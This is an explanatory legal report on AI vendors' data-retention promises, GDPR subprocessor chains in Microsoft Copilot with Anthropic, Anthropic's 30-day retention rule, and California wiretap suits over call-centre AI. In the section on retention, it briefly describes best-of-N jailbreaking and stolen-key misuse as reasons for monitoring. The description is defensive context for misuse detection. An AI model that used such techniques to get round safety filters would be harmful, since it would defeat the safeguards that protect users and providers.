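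The firm's own position depends on the wording of its contract with a shop. If the contract says "our model provider deletes your data within 30 days", the firm has broken it, even though the firm did nothing wrong. The firm could argue that a court order made the promise impossible to keep. American contract law sometimes excuses a party on that ground, but not if the party took on the risk. OpenAI's policy had mentioned the risk, and the firm left it out of its contract. The firm could also have applied for zero data retention or moved to another provider, so a court might not accept that the promise was impossible to keep. The shop might still struggle to prove a loss if nobody outside OpenAI's legal team ever saw the messages.

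The firm needed to promise to delete data within 30 days "unless we or our suppliers are legally required to keep it". OpenAI's own exception, "unless we are legally required to keep it", would not have been enough if the firm had copied it word for word, because it would have covered only an order against the firm, and this order was against its supplier.

The exception can also apply without a court order, because American litigants must keep relevant evidence once they expect a lawsuit. The publishers say OpenAI should therefore have suspended its routine deletion in December 2023, when the Times sued. OpenAI replies that it explained its deletion practices to the Times's lawyers in February 2024 and that they raised no objection for ten months. If the publishers are right, the law already required OpenAI to keep at least some logs while it was telling API customers that it removed them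 after 30 days.

### The duty to correct

A statement can be true when a company makes it and false by the time a customer relies on it. In *With v O'Flanagan* (1936), the leading English case, a doctor selling his practice said truthfully in January that it earned about £2,000 a year. He then fell ill, and by the time the buyer signed in May, the practice was earning almost nothing. The Court of Appeal let the buyer undo the purchase because the doctor should have told him that income had fallen. American courts often apply a similar rule to business deals.

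When each shop signed up therefore matters for the small firm. The firm's web page was true in 2024, so a shop that joined then would need a promise in its contract in order to sue. A shop that read the same page and joined in July 2025 relied on a false statement. The firm had little excuse for leaving the page up by then, since OpenAI had published its explanation on 5 June. The FTC could also treat the page as deceptive without showing that the firm meant to mislead anyone.

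Even a prompt correction could have come too late. A message sent on 1 May should have been gone from OpenAI's systems by 31 May, five days before Lightcap's page appeared. The order was public from the start, but a ten-person firm is unlikely to follow its suppliers' lawsuits.

Once the firm knew, it should have changed the page and written to existing shops, even if the page already said "unless legally required". Readers take that phrase to mean a rare request about a particular person. From May to September 2025 the exception applied to all ordinary API traffic, so repeating "30 days" would have misled people. Once told, some shops might have asked the firm to change supplier. In *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats*, Willison expected OpenAI to lose API customers to providers whose retention policies the order did not override.

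### The conflict with data-protection law

OpenAI told Wang in January 2025 that "numerous privacy laws and regulations" around the world give people a right to have data deleted. Wang acknowledged these laws in her order but required OpenAI to keep the data anyway. American courts have long had that power. In *Aérospatiale* (1987), the Supreme Court held that a foreign law against handing over evidence does not stop an American court from ordering a party to do so. *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*, by Maatman, Donoho and Ryan, advises companies that judges will not accept a conflict with privacy law as a sufficient excuse for deleting evidence. It recommends building systems that can pause deletion for particular users, regions or products.

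If the shop is European, the small firm could be answerable to it even if OpenAI complied with its contract with the firm. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the shop would usually be the controller, the small firm its processor, and OpenAI a subprocessor, meaning a company that handles personal data for a processor. A processor may depart from the controller's instructions when EU or member state law requires it, but an order from a court in Manhattan is not enough. If a subprocessor fails in its data-protection duties, the first processor remains fully liable to the controller.

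OpenAI would have some defence, because the GDPR's right to erasure does not apply where someone needs the data for legal claims. That defence is easier to make for consumer ChatGPT, where OpenAI decides how to use the data, than for messages it handles on a shop's behalf.

The October stipulation eased the conflict by letting OpenAI delete European data, but its wording suits ChatGPT better than the API. The exemption covers data from "user requests originating from within" Europe. When a shopper in Munich types into the assistant, the request reaches OpenAI from the firm's server, which may be in Virginia. The stipulation does not specify which location counts, so a firm with its server outside Europe could not safely tell the shop that OpenAI had been free to delete its customers' messages.

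### Why zero data retention held up

The order did not affect customers with zero data retention, because OpenAI had never stored their messages and so had nothing to preserve. When a company stores messages and promises to delete them later, a court can order it to keep them.

This protection has limits. In *Columbia Pictures v. Bunnell* (2007), film studios sued TorrentSpy, a website that helped people find pirated films. TorrentSpy had switched off its logs, but a federal court in California held that data passing briefly through the server's memory was evidence and ordered the site to start saving it. Such orders are rare, but a court could in principle make one against a model developer. The developer can also change the arrangement, as Anthropic did in 2026 when it introduced a 30-day retention rule.

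The small firm and the shop also have their own logs. With zero data retention switched on, the firm could accurately say, "We have set up our account so that OpenAI does not store your messages. We keep our own copy for 30 days, or longer if a court orders us to." It would have to recheck the first sentence whenever it changed models or started using another part of the API.

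## Claude inside Microsoft's products

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an AI assistant that works inside Word, Excel, Outlook and Microsoft's other office software. Microsoft first built it on OpenAI's models and added Anthropic's Claude in September 2025. Customers who chose Claude had to accept Anthropic's terms, and Anthropic was responsible if something went wrong with their data. In January 2026 Microsoft took on that responsibility. In June Anthropic released a more capable model, Claude Fable 5, and required customers to let it keep their data for 30 days. Microsoft offered that model in Copilot, but customers again had to accept Anthropic's terms.

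Microsoft deploys Copilot and is also a host. It sells access to Claude through Microsoft Foundry, a service on its Azure cloud, to firms that build their own products. The terms for Foundry differ from those for Copilot.

Staff at a hypothetical furniture retailer in Munich use Copilot to summarise customers' complaints. The complaints contain names, addresses and sometimes an account of an injury from a collapsing chair. The retailer tells its customers that their data stays in the EU and that it deletes each complaint after dealing with it.

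### Subprocessors under the GDPR

Under the GDPR the retailer is the controller and Microsoft is its processor. If Microsoft brings in Anthropic as a subprocessor, Article 28 applies.

Microsoft needs the retailer's written authorisation first. The retailer can approve one named company or give a general authorisation in advance. Under a general authorisation, Microsoft must tell the retailer about each new subprocessor it plans to use and give the retailer a chance to object. Large cloud companies use general authorisation because they cannot ask every customer to approve every supplier. The GDPR sets no minimum notice period.

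Under Article 28, Microsoft must also bind Anthropic by contract to the same data-protection duties that Microsoft owes the retailer, such as following instructions, keeping the data secure and deleting it when the service ends. A term that a company must repeat in its contracts with its own suppliers is called a flow-down clause.

Microsoft remains fully liable for Anthropic's failures, so the retailer can claim against Microsoft, which can then try to recover the money from Anthropic. Article 28 doesn't set the amount of compensation, so a liability cap in Microsoft's contract may still limit what the retailer receives.

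The retailer's customers can claim compensation from the controller under Article 82 of the GDPR if a breach of the regulation causes them damage. They can also claim from a processor that broke its own duties under the GDPR or went against the controller's instructions. They need no contract with either, so a European shopper has a stronger position against a model developer than under contract law alone.

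Microsoft is liable for Anthropic under Article 28 only if Microsoft engages it. If the retailer engages Anthropic directly, the retailer has two processors, and each answers for itself.

### September 2025: Anthropic's terms

On 24 September 2025 Microsoft made Claude available to Copilot customers in its early-access programme if their administrators opted in. They could use it in Researcher, which compiles reports from the web and a company's own files, and in Copilot Studio, a tool for building AI agents. Microsoft (2025) told them that Claude ran outside Microsoft-managed environments and that Anthropic's terms of service applied. Anthropic gave customers the same two warnings in *Claude is now available in Microsoft 365 Copilot*.

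Customers who opted in gave up several contractual protections. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Use of Anthropic AI Models Creates Concerns for Tenants* (2025) quotes Microsoft's documentation, which told them that Claude would not be covered by Microsoft's Product Terms or its Data Protection Addendum, the contract in which Microsoft accepts its duties as a processor. Microsoft also withdrew its commitments on data location, auditing and service levels, and its Customer Copyright Commitment, an indemnity against copyright claims. In December, Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft to Enable Anthropic Models by Default* (2025) said the launch seemed rushed and raised concerns about the lack of audit detail when Researcher used Claude.

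For the Munich retailer, Anthropic was probably a processor in its own right. By opting in, the retailer accepted Anthropic's data processing agreement and instructed Microsoft to send Anthropic the complaints. The retailer then had to satisfy itself that Anthropic would protect the data, and Microsoft was not liable if Anthropic didn't. An administrator could opt in with one switch in Microsoft's settings, perhaps without showing the terms to a lawyer. But Microsoft had stated the consequences plainly, so the retailer would struggle to blame it.

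A claim against Anthropic might not have been worth much, because Anthropic's liability cap depends on the customer's fees and a Copilot customer pays Microsoft. Anthropic could argue that the retailer had paid it nothing and that the cap was therefore close to zero.

### January 2026: Microsoft takes responsibility

Anthropic became a Microsoft subprocessor on 7 January 2026. Microsoft now applies its Product Terms and Data Protection Addendum to Claude in Copilot, and its copyright commitment also covers Claude's output there. Microsoft described the change to administrators as an extension of its contractual commitments and data-protection standards, in a notice reproduced in itelio's *Anthropic models will be available by default in Copilot experiences*.

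Berry (2026) pointed out in *Data Risks*, a note for the research firm Directions on Microsoft, that Microsoft still sent the data to Anthropic's data centres, which were mostly on Amazon's and Google's clouds and mainly in the United States. If Anthropic had leaked the retailer's complaints in December, the retailer would have had to claim against Anthropic, but Microsoft would have been liable for the same leak after the retailer moved to the new arrangement.

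Berry's point also means that the chain probably had a fourth link, because Microsoft used Anthropic, and Anthropic used Amazon or Google, which compete with Microsoft. In an October 2024 opinion, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, said that a controller should have the identity of every processor and subprocessor in the chain readily available. A retailer that listed only Microsoft in its records would not have met that standard.

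Microsoft handled authorisation through a switch in its settings, which appeared on 8 December, 30 days before the change took effect. Microsoft set the switch to "on" for most commercial customers, so a customer who did nothing was taking part. That is consistent with a general authorisation, provided the customer received notice and could object. Microsoft set the switch to "off" in the EU, the UK and the countries of the European Free Trade Association, such as Norway and Switzerland. The Munich retailer therefore had to turn Claude on, which is much better evidence of consent than doing nothing. Even customers who had accepted Anthropic's terms in the autumn had to opt in again.

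Microsoft excluded Claude from one commitment, the EU Data Boundary, under which it stores and processes European customers' data within the EU and EFTA. The GDPR allows companies to send personal data to the United States with approved safeguards, so the exclusion did not make Claude unlawful for European customers. But the retailer had told its own customers that their data stayed in the EU, and that became false the first time an employee used Claude on a complaint. The retailer had no claim against Microsoft because Microsoft had disclosed the exclusion.

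By spring this could happen without anyone at the retailer changing a setting. Microsoft added a separate switch for Claude in Copilot's Excel and PowerPoint features, with Word to follow in the summer. It turned the switch on by default for EU, EFTA and UK customers whose accounts were created after 25 March 2026, and told older customers to look up their own default. itelio's *Anthropic Models for Copilot in Word, Excel, and PowerPoint on by Default* gives the starting date as 4 May. Anthropic is already a subprocessor when a new customer signs up, so Microsoft can reasonably argue that the customer has authorised it. It is less reasonable to expect a new customer who has heard of the EU Data Boundary to guess that a default setting in Excel sends data outside it.

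### Anthropic's 30-day rule

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. The same day, a rule took effect under which Anthropic keeps prompts and outputs from its Covered Models for 30 days on every platform. Covered Models are its most capable "Mythos-class" models and any later ones of similar ability. Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, with extra safeguards against misuse in areas such as hacking and biology. In practice, the rule affected only customers with zero data retention.

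Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks only become visible across many requests. One is best-of-N jailbreaking, in which someone sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request, hoping the model answers one. Comparing a month's messages will reveal the repeated attempts, which a filter that checks each message without storing it may miss. Anthropic gives espionage and data extortion as larger examples. In September it added stolen passwords and access keys, which a thief can use to send requests that look ordinary individually.

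The argument for keeping data for some time is convincing, but Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* notes that Anthropic never argued for 30 days in particular. A patient attacker could spread requests over two months, while a hospital or law firm with a duty of confidentiality might object to keeping data for even one day.

Anthropic says that by default none of its staff can read the stored conversations. If its automated systems flag one as potentially harmful, a small group of approved reviewers can open it, and a log they cannot alter records each access. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it. It may keep flagged conversations for up to two years, according to Anthropic's *API and data retention*. Anthropic's promise not to train on customers'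 content also covers the retained data.

Where the data is stored depends on how the customer buys Claude. The table also shows which services had an alternative by late November 2026, when customers could start storing the data themselves.

| Service | Data processor | Who holds the retained data | Customer-held storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude directly from Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Public beta |
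| Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic | Anthropic | Public beta |
| Amazon Bedrock | Amazon | Amazon | Public beta |
| Google Cloud, managed by Google | Google | Google | Public beta |
| Microsoft Foundry | Anthropic | Probably Anthropic | "Coming soon" |
| Fable 5 in Microsoft 365 Copilot | Anthropic | Anthropic | Not announced |

Amazon sells Claude in two ways. With Bedrock, Amazon runs the model and acts as the data processor. With Claude Platform on AWS (Amazon Web Services), a company buys access through Amazon, but Anthropic handles the data. If a company tells its customers only that it uses "Claude on Amazon", they can't tell which of the two holds their messages.

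The Bedrock and Google entries are less certain than they look. Under its service terms, Anthropic processes data from a Covered Model on the customer's behalf even when another company hosts the model, but its documentation names the host as the processor. Both could be correct if the logs stay on Amazon's machines and Anthropic analyses them there. A deployer that must give its customers a list of subprocessors should ask before leaving Anthropic off it.

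### June 2026: Fable 5 in Copilot

Microsoft now divides the models in its products into those it hosts, those from subprocessors, and those from "independent processors". Its Data Protection Addendum covers the first two. For models from independent processors, the commitments depend on the provider and the model.

Claude is in two of these categories. Anthropic supplies the older Claude models in Copilot as a subprocessor, and Microsoft is liable for what Anthropic does with the data. Fable 5 is an optional preview under Anthropic's commercial terms and data-protection addendum, and Microsoft leaves it off by default. For models like this, Microsoft tells customers, "the model provider, not Microsoft, controls how data is stored and processed", and Anthropic answers for itself. An employee could use both an older Claude model and Fable 5 in the same Copilot window.

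Microsoft's word "controls" is awkward for Anthropic, which calls itself a processor. Under Article 28, a processor that decides the purposes and means of processing counts as a controller for that processing. Anthropic can argue that it keeps the data on customers' instructions, because they agree to the 30-day retention period, and that catching a thief who is using a customer's stolen key helps that customer. But Anthropic set the period, chose what to look for and made retention a condition of using the model. It also looks for patterns across accounts, which no single customer could ask it to do. Keeping flagged conversations for two years looks even more like processing for Anthropic's own purposes. A regulator could reasonably decide that Anthropic is a controller for at least that part, and Anthropic would then need its own legal basis for keeping the data.

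If the retailer turns on Fable 5, Anthropic may hold a complaint for up to 30 days after the retailer has deleted it, so the retailer would have to change what it tells customers about deletion. It would again have to do its own checks on Anthropic, and any claim it made would fall under a cap based on fees it may never have paid to Anthropic.

Customers can't use the location of their data to work out which company is responsible for it. In Foundry, Microsoft handles requests to Claude in Azure, but Anthropic is the data processor and gives the service-level guarantee, as Virtualization Review's *As Fable Mythos Flounder from Feds Claude Flies on Foundry* (2026) reports. With the older Claude models in Copilot, the data goes to Anthropic's computers, but Microsoft is responsible for it.

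In June, Microsoft advertised zero data retention for Claude in Foundry. Foundry customers with zero data retention had to set up a separate Azure subscription with retention on before they could use Fable 5.

### Microsoft's block on its own staff

Within days of the launch, Microsoft stopped its employees from using Fable 5. *Microsoft blocks Claude Fable 5 for employees* (Okemwa, 2026) reported on 12 June that the ban was temporary and that Microsoft was worried about sensitive information being exposed in Anthropic's systems. PYMNTS's *Microsoft Balks at Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 Data Retention Policy* also linked Microsoft's objection to the 30-day rule and the longer period for flagged content.

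Microsoft had meanwhile announced Fable 5 for customers of Foundry and of GitHub Copilot, its programming assistant. It had told Copilot customers about the data retention and let them decide whether to accept it. Microsoft made the same decision for itself, even though it looks bad to sell a product that its own staff may not use. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Restricts Claude Fable 5 Access Amid AI Safety Review* notes that a company like Microsoft handles proprietary code, customers' sensitive information and regulated data, and zero data retention exists to avoid the compliance questions these raise. Microsoft has presumably promised many customers to limit who receives their data, and an employee who pasted a customer's file into Fable 5 might have broken such a promise.

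Many Copilot customers have made similar promises, but few have as many lawyers to check a new model's terms in the week it appears. Microsoft's decision to leave Fable 5 off by default therefore helped these customers more than the warning in its documentation did.

### Storage that the customer controls

In July Anthropic still applied the rule to every organisation with zero data retention. On 1 September it announced an alternative, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), which it had designed with more than 100 customers, including large banks. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) describes a system in which the customer keeps the prompts and outputs in its own cloud storage, under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of that data for signs of serious misuse and alert the customer if they find any.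 The customer's own staff then investigate, so no Anthropic employee has to read the data.

Anthropic's account of why customers wanted this shows how Article 28 works in practice. Many saw the security benefit of retention, but to add another company that holds sensitive data, they had to notify all their own customers and update their contracts. A bank with thousands of business clients might need months for that, and some clients could object. If the data stays with a cloud provider the bank already uses, the bank may have much less to renegotiate.

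Anthropic gave eligible customers zero data retention on Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1, until EFS was ready. TechRadar's headline, "Fable enterprise user data won't be retained by Anthropic", omitted the eligibility condition, so a firm that read only the headline could have missed it.

Anthropic opened EFS as a public beta in November. *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported the change on 23 November, and *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) described who runs the system two days later. On Bedrock and Google's managed version of Claude, Amazon and Google operate the safeguards themselves, and the data never leaves their environment. Elsewhere, Anthropic's systems do the analysis. The alerts, called Safety Cases, contain neither prompts nor responses. Foundry customers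 still had to wait for EFS, and neither Anthropic's September list of supported products nor Pogorelec's includes Microsoft 365 Copilot.

EFS changes who stores the data, but Anthropic remains a processor wherever its own systems analyze it, because under the GDPR, reading data is processing even if the reader keeps no copy. A deployer that buys directly from Anthropic must still name it as a subprocessor, while one that uses Bedrock may be able to name only Amazon, though the uncertainty about Anthropic's service terms remains.

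The customer also takes on new responsibilities. Its security staff must handle the alerts, and a company that ignores a warning about a stolen key can no longer say it didn't know. A court can order the customer to preserve the logs, as a New York court ordered OpenAI to do in 2025. The customer also can't tell its own users that nobody stores their messages, because it stores them itself.

The small firm that sells assistants to online shops may not qualify for EFS. If it has ordinary zero data retention, it can keep using Claude models that are not Covered Models. If one of its engineers requests Fable 5, even by mistake, Anthropic's system returns an error unless the firm has turned on retention. The firm can turn on retention for a single workspace, which keeps experiments with Fable 5 separate from shoppers' messages.

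Customers have less protection against using the wrong feature. Batch processing, which lets a customer send many requests at once and collect the answers later, requires Anthropic to store them for 29 days. Anthropic stores uploaded files until the customer deletes them or they expire. It warns customers with ordinary zero data retention not to rely on its system to block such features. An engineer who moves the firm's nightly summaries to batch processing would make the statement "our model provider stores nothing" false without seeing an error message. The statement is too strong even without such a mistake, because Anthropic may store content under these agreements to comply with the law or combat misuse, and it always keeps the results of its safety checks.

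### The shared responsibility model

The shared responsibility model is cloud companies' standard way of explaining who does what. It comes from security. When companies began renting servers instead of running their own, they needed to know who would lock the building, update the operating system and manage the passwords. Amazon says it is responsible for security "of" the cloud and the customer for security "in" the cloud. The division depends on the product. A customer renting a bare server has to update the operating system itself, while a customer using finished software, such as webmail, mainly looks after its accounts and data.

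The division has consequences. In 2019 an intruder got through a misconfigured firewall that the bank Capital One ran on Amazon's cloud, and copied information about roughly 100 million Americans. The bank's regulator fined it $80 million for moving to the cloud without properly assessing the risks.

Microsoft and Amazon have both published versions for AI. Microsoft's has three layers. The platform layer contains the model and the computers it runs on, the application layer contains the product around the model, and the usage layer covers what people do with it. Microsoft takes on most of the work if the customer buys Copilot, and much less if it brings its own model to rented machines. Amazon's 2023 *Generative AI Security Scoping Matrix* has five categories, ranging from using a public chatbot to training a model from scratch. The Munich retailer is in the second, because it uses AI inside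 business software it bought. The small firm is in the third, because it builds its own product on a model someone else trained.

The table applies Microsoft's layers to the retailer and the small firm, and adds Anthropic, which neither company's scheme treats separately.

| Layer | Retailer using Claude in Copilot | Small firm building on Claude through a host |
|---|---|---|
| Platform: computers and network | Microsoft, with Anthropic as its subprocessor; Anthropic alone for Fable 5 | The host |
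| Platform: training and built-in refusals | Anthropic does the work; Microsoft chose the model | Anthropic does the work; the firm chose the model |
| Platform: stored prompts and outputs | Microsoft; Anthropic for Fable 5 | The host on Bedrock; Anthropic on Foundry |
| Application: instructions, filters, connected data | Microsoft, except for agents the retailer builds | The firm |
| Usage: accounts, permissions, staff training | The retailer | The firm and each shop |
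| Usage: decisions based on the answers | The retailer | Each shop |

This kind of table is useful for finding jobs that nobody is doing. If the firm assumes that the host filters abusive messages and the host assumes that the firm does, the table will show the gap before a shopper runs into it. But it doesn't give anyone a right to compensation, which depends on the contracts and the law. In January, Microsoft changed who answers for Claude in Copilot without moving the data.

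The cloud companies' versions also have only two parties, the provider and the customer. That made sense when Amazon owned the servers and wrote the software on them. With Claude, the customer certainly cannot retrain the model or explain why it gave a particular answer, and the host may not be able to either. The cloud companies' versions treat the developer, if they include it at all, as part of the provider's platform, but for a Copilot customer who turns on Fable 5, that platform includes a separate company with its own terms.

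They also don't deal well with how the model behaves. Microsoft's platform and application layers include safety systems that can stop an attacker from manipulating the model or block a violent reply, but a wrong answer is a different problem. Suppose Copilot summarises 400 complaints for the retailer and leaves out the three about a chair that collapses. Nobody has broken in, every filter has worked, and the data is where it should be. The retailer keeps selling the chair, and when another customer falls, the retailer will have to explain why it relied on the summary.

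These schemes don't cover marketing. The small firm has to keep its web page accurate itself, so it needs someone to read Anthropic's and the host's notices each time it changes models, features or cloud services.

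## Call-centre AI and the promise not to train on customers' data

The small firm might add an assistant that answers the shops' telephones, buy the voice software from another company, and tell the shops that nobody trains AI on their customers' calls. A shopper who calls has no contract with the software company, so under contract law alone she could do little if it misused the call. In California, a wiretap law from 1967 lets callers sue the software company directly for $5,000 per violation, without proving any loss. Some courts have allowed these claims to go ahead even where the software company said it had never trained on the calls.

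### Calls to Verizon and Domino's

*Ambriz v. Google* concerns Google Cloud Contact Center AI, which Google sells to other companies for their call centres. The software can talk to callers itself, or transcribe a call as it happens and suggest replies to a human agent. Misael Ambriz called Verizon, and other plaintiffs called other companies. They say nobody told them that Google was transcribing and analysing their calls.

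Google's terms allowed it to use call data for its own purposes if the business customer gave permission, according to ZwillGen's *Federal Judge Allows Google Customer Service AI Class Action to Proceed* (2025). Google said it did not train on calls without that permission, and that it had only supplied a tool, like a tape recorder. In *Ambriz v. Google, LLC*, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California first dismissed the complaint but let Ambriz amend it. On 10 February 2025 it refused to dismiss the amended version.

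*Taylor v. ConverseNow Technologies, Inc* (2025), in the same court, arose from a phone order for pizza. Eliza Taylor called a Domino's in Delano, California, and gave her name, address and card number to an automated voice that answered as Domino's. According to her complaint, the voice was software from ConverseNow, which answers calls for more than a thousand restaurants, and nobody told her that another company was on the line.

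ConverseNow had publicly described how it used calls, but it had not told the callers themselves. It advertised a "self-learning system" that improved by processing millions of conversations a month, and its privacy policy let it use the information to improve its products and advertisements. Its staff sometimes listened in to help with difficult orders. Taylor's complaint concerned her address and card number, but ConverseNow argued that "there is no privacy or confidentiality interest in pepperoni, sausage, or mushrooms". On 11 August 2025 Judge Susan Illston let all her claims proceed.

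Both rulings came at an early stage, when a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides only whether they make a plausible claim. Neither court has found that Google or ConverseNow broke the law. The court doesn't appear to have published a later ruling in Taylor's case. The plaintiffs suing Google have rewritten their complaint twice more, first in March 2026, according to MLex's *Second amended US complaint filed in wiretap case against Google* (2026). Google asked the court to dismiss the latest version in June and filed its final written arguments on 10 September, MLex's *Google files reply in support of dismissing US wiretap case* (2026) reports. The motion still appears to be pending.

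### Two tests for an eavesdropper

Section 631 of the California Invasion of Privacy Act covers tapping a telephone line, reading a message in transit without the consent of everyone involved, using information obtained in either of those ways, and helping someone else do any of these things. The law does not treat a party to a conversation as eavesdropping on it. The shop is a party to its customer's call, so the main question is whether its software supplier counts as part of the shop or as a third party.

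Judges usually start from two California cases. In *Rogers v. Ulrich* (1975), a man taped his own telephone conversation and later played it to others. He had not broken section 631, because the other person knew he was listening. In *Ribas v. Clark* (1985), a woman asked someone to listen in secretly while she spoke to her ex-husband. The ex-husband had a claim against the listener, even though the woman had invited her. AI suppliers argue that their role is like that of the tape recorder in *Rogers*, while callers argue that it is like that of the listener in *Ribas*.

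Some courts decide between them by looking at whether the supplier used the conversation for its own purposes. Lawyers call this the extension test, because a supplier that only serves its customer is an extension of that customer. In *Graham v. Noom* (2021), the supplier, FullStory, recorded visitors' clicks and keystrokes on a diet company's website and stored them for the diet company to study. Nobody alleged that FullStory used the recordings itself, so the court treated it as a tool, like a tape recorder.

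Other courts apply the capability test from *Javier v. Assurance IQ* (2023), under which a supplier counts as a third party if it *could* use the conversation for itself, whether or not it does. The judge reasoned that section 631 already has a separate clause against using intercepted information, and that this clause would add nothing if a plaintiff had to prove use before the supplier counted as a third party. He also noted that the court in *Ribas* had not cared what the listener meant to do with what she heard.

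The courts in *Ambriz* and *Taylor* both chose the capability test, but the choice mattered much more in *Ambriz*. ConverseNow had publicly said it learned from calls, so Taylor could probably have satisfied either test. Google denied using the calls, and the callers' case depended on what its terms permitted. The judge inferred from the clause about customers' permission that Google was able to use the data. Google argued that its contracts barred this without permission, but National Law Review's *Extension Vs. Capability* (2025) reports that the court thought the bar did not affect what Google was able to do.

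The table shows how each test would probably apply to a voice supplier.

| Supplier's position | Extension test | Capability test |
|---|---|---|
| It trains on the calls | Third party | Third party |
| It may train if the deployer agrees, and the deployer has refused | Part of the deployer | Third party |
| Its contract forbids training, but it stores the calls | Part of the deployer | Probably a third party |
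| It has no technical means of keeping or reusing the calls | Part of the deployer | Probably part of the deployer |

The second row should worry the small firm, because it describes the standard promise not to train. OpenAI's and Anthropic's promises both make an exception for customers who agree to training. If the firm's voice supplier has a similar clause and the firm has never agreed to training, the firm's statement to the shops is true. But under the capability test, a caller can cite that clause as evidence that the supplier could train on the calls if the firm later agreed. The caller has no say in that decision and may never have heard of either company.

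The best argument for the capability test is that a caller cannot inspect a supplier's servers, so a rule based on actual use would often leave her unable to bring a claim. But the test gives a supplier little reason to promise not to train, since it may face the same lawsuit as one that trains on everything. It would be more sensible to treat an enforceable ban on training as at least some evidence that the supplier is a tool.

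A complaint can still fail under the capability test. In *Yockey v. Salesforce*, the court adopted the test in 2023 but rejected the complaint because it had not adequately alleged that Salesforce could use customers' chats for anything except serving its client. The plaintiff succeeded in 2024 after adding details of how Salesforce used chats to train its AI. Other judges have since taken the *Ambriz* approach. *Recent GenAI Class Actions Build on Early Successes and Break New Ground* (Farley and Saladrigas, 2026) describes a November 2025 ruling against Invoca, which analyses companies' sales and support calls. That ruling also relied on the capability test, though the callers had alleged that Invoca actually used their conversations as well.

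### Telling the caller

A supplier can avoid the argument about tests if everyone on the call has consented. But the deployer talks to the callers, so this defence depends on what the deployer told them. This reverses the usual problem in this chain, where the deployer relies on statements from suppliers upstream.

Google is now making this defence. In June 2026 it said that Home Depot, Uber, Discover and Verizon had told callers that outside service providers recorded and assisted with calls. Google "strictly requires" its customers to make such disclosures, it said, according to MLex's *Google says amended US complaint in wiretap case still fails* (2026). The plaintiffs answered that Google needed separate consent and could not rely on those companies' policies for it, as MLex's *Google must face amended US claims in wiretap case, plaintiffs say* (2026) reports.

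The wording of the notice may therefore matter a great deal. *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply* (Bleicher and Landis, 2026) describes a new lawsuit against SoundHound, whose voice agent answered a woman's call to a Chipotle restaurant. She heard that the call "will be recorded", but says this didn't tell her that an outside AI company was receiving the call and would use it to improve its models. She quotes SoundHound's privacy policy as evidence that the company did so.

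The small firm should ask each shop to play a message before the assistant starts listening, such as "An AI assistant run by another company will answer and transcribe this call." If the supplier may train on calls, the message should include that. The law firm Goodwin advises suppliers to disclose the technology and get consent from both sides of the conversation. A sentence in the shop's online privacy policy would be much weaker protection, because someone ringing about a parcel has no reason to read it first.

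### The Ninth Circuit's two decisions

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, ruled for companies in two related cases in the summer of 2025. Each plaintiff lost because she couldn't show what had happened to her information or how it had harmed her.

*Gutierrez v. Converse*, decided on 9 July, concerned the chat window on the shoe company's website. Salesforce supplied the software and stored the transcripts. Nora Gutierrez, who had used the chat, sued Converse for helping Salesforce wiretap her. The case had reached the stage where she needed evidence. National Law Review reports that, at best, she could show that Salesforce was able to read her messages. Her claim failed because she could not show that it had read them or tried to.

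This is consistent with *Ambriz* because the two rulings deal with different parts of the law. The capability test decides whether a supplier is a third party. A plaintiff must then prove that the third party actually read the message in transit, not just that it could. A caller suing Google will eventually need evidence of this too.

She may find it easier to get than Gutierrez did. Salesforce could pass a chat between a shopper and a human agent without looking at the words, but an AI supplier's software has to process the words to answer them. Google argued in *Ambriz* that its software had done the listening and was not a "person" under the statute. The court replied that Google had acted through its software. *Gutierrez* therefore gives more protection to companies that transmit and store conversations than to those whose models take part in them. The decision is also unpublished, so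 lower courts need not follow it.

One of the three judges, Jay Bybee, would have gone further and ruled that the clause on tapping telephone lines does not apply to the internet, because California's legislators could not have imagined smartphones in 1967. That reasoning would help a shop with a chat window, at least under that clause, but would do little for a company whose AI answers the telephone.

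*Popa v. Microsoft*, decided on 26 August, was about standing, the right to bring a case in federal court. The plaintiff sued under Pennsylvania's wiretap law after visiting a website that used Microsoft's Clarity, a tool that replays visitors' clicks and mouse movements. To have standing she needed a concrete injury, and a violation of the statute alone did not count as one. The court found that Clarity had collected nothing embarrassing or otherwise private about her, and compared the monitoring to a shop assistant watching customers.

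Aiello argues in *The Collapse of Capability Theory* that *Popa* could end capability claims in federal court, because the ability to cause harm is not harm. The argument is strong where a plaintiff can't say what the supplier received. In July 2026 a federal judge dismissed *Thele v. Google*, a case about AI features in Gmail and other Google services, because the plaintiffs had not identified any personal information that the AI had accessed. They have since amended their complaint. Taylor, however, says she read out her card number to a company she didn't know was there. Such secret listening looks much more like an invasion of privacy that courts have long recognised. In January 2026 a federal judge in Illinois found standing for this reason in a case about calls to dental clinics.

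Even if courts read *Popa* broadly, plaintiffs could still sue in state courts, which don't have to apply the federal rule on standing. The woman suing SoundHound filed in a California state court and made no federal claim. Bleicher and Landis think she probably did this to keep the case there.

### When the deployer is liable too

Taylor sued only ConverseNow, but she could have tried to sue Domino's too. A restaurant or shop can't wiretap a call it is a party to, but the fourth clause of section 631 covers anyone who "aids, agrees with, employs, or conspires with" a wiretapper. Hiring an AI supplier could fit that wording. Squire Patton Boggs' *Extra Large PII-zza* (2025) treats *Taylor* as a warning to companies that use such software for this reason. Home Depot has already faced a claim that it helped Google listen to its customers, according to National Law Review's *Major Lawsuit Alert*.

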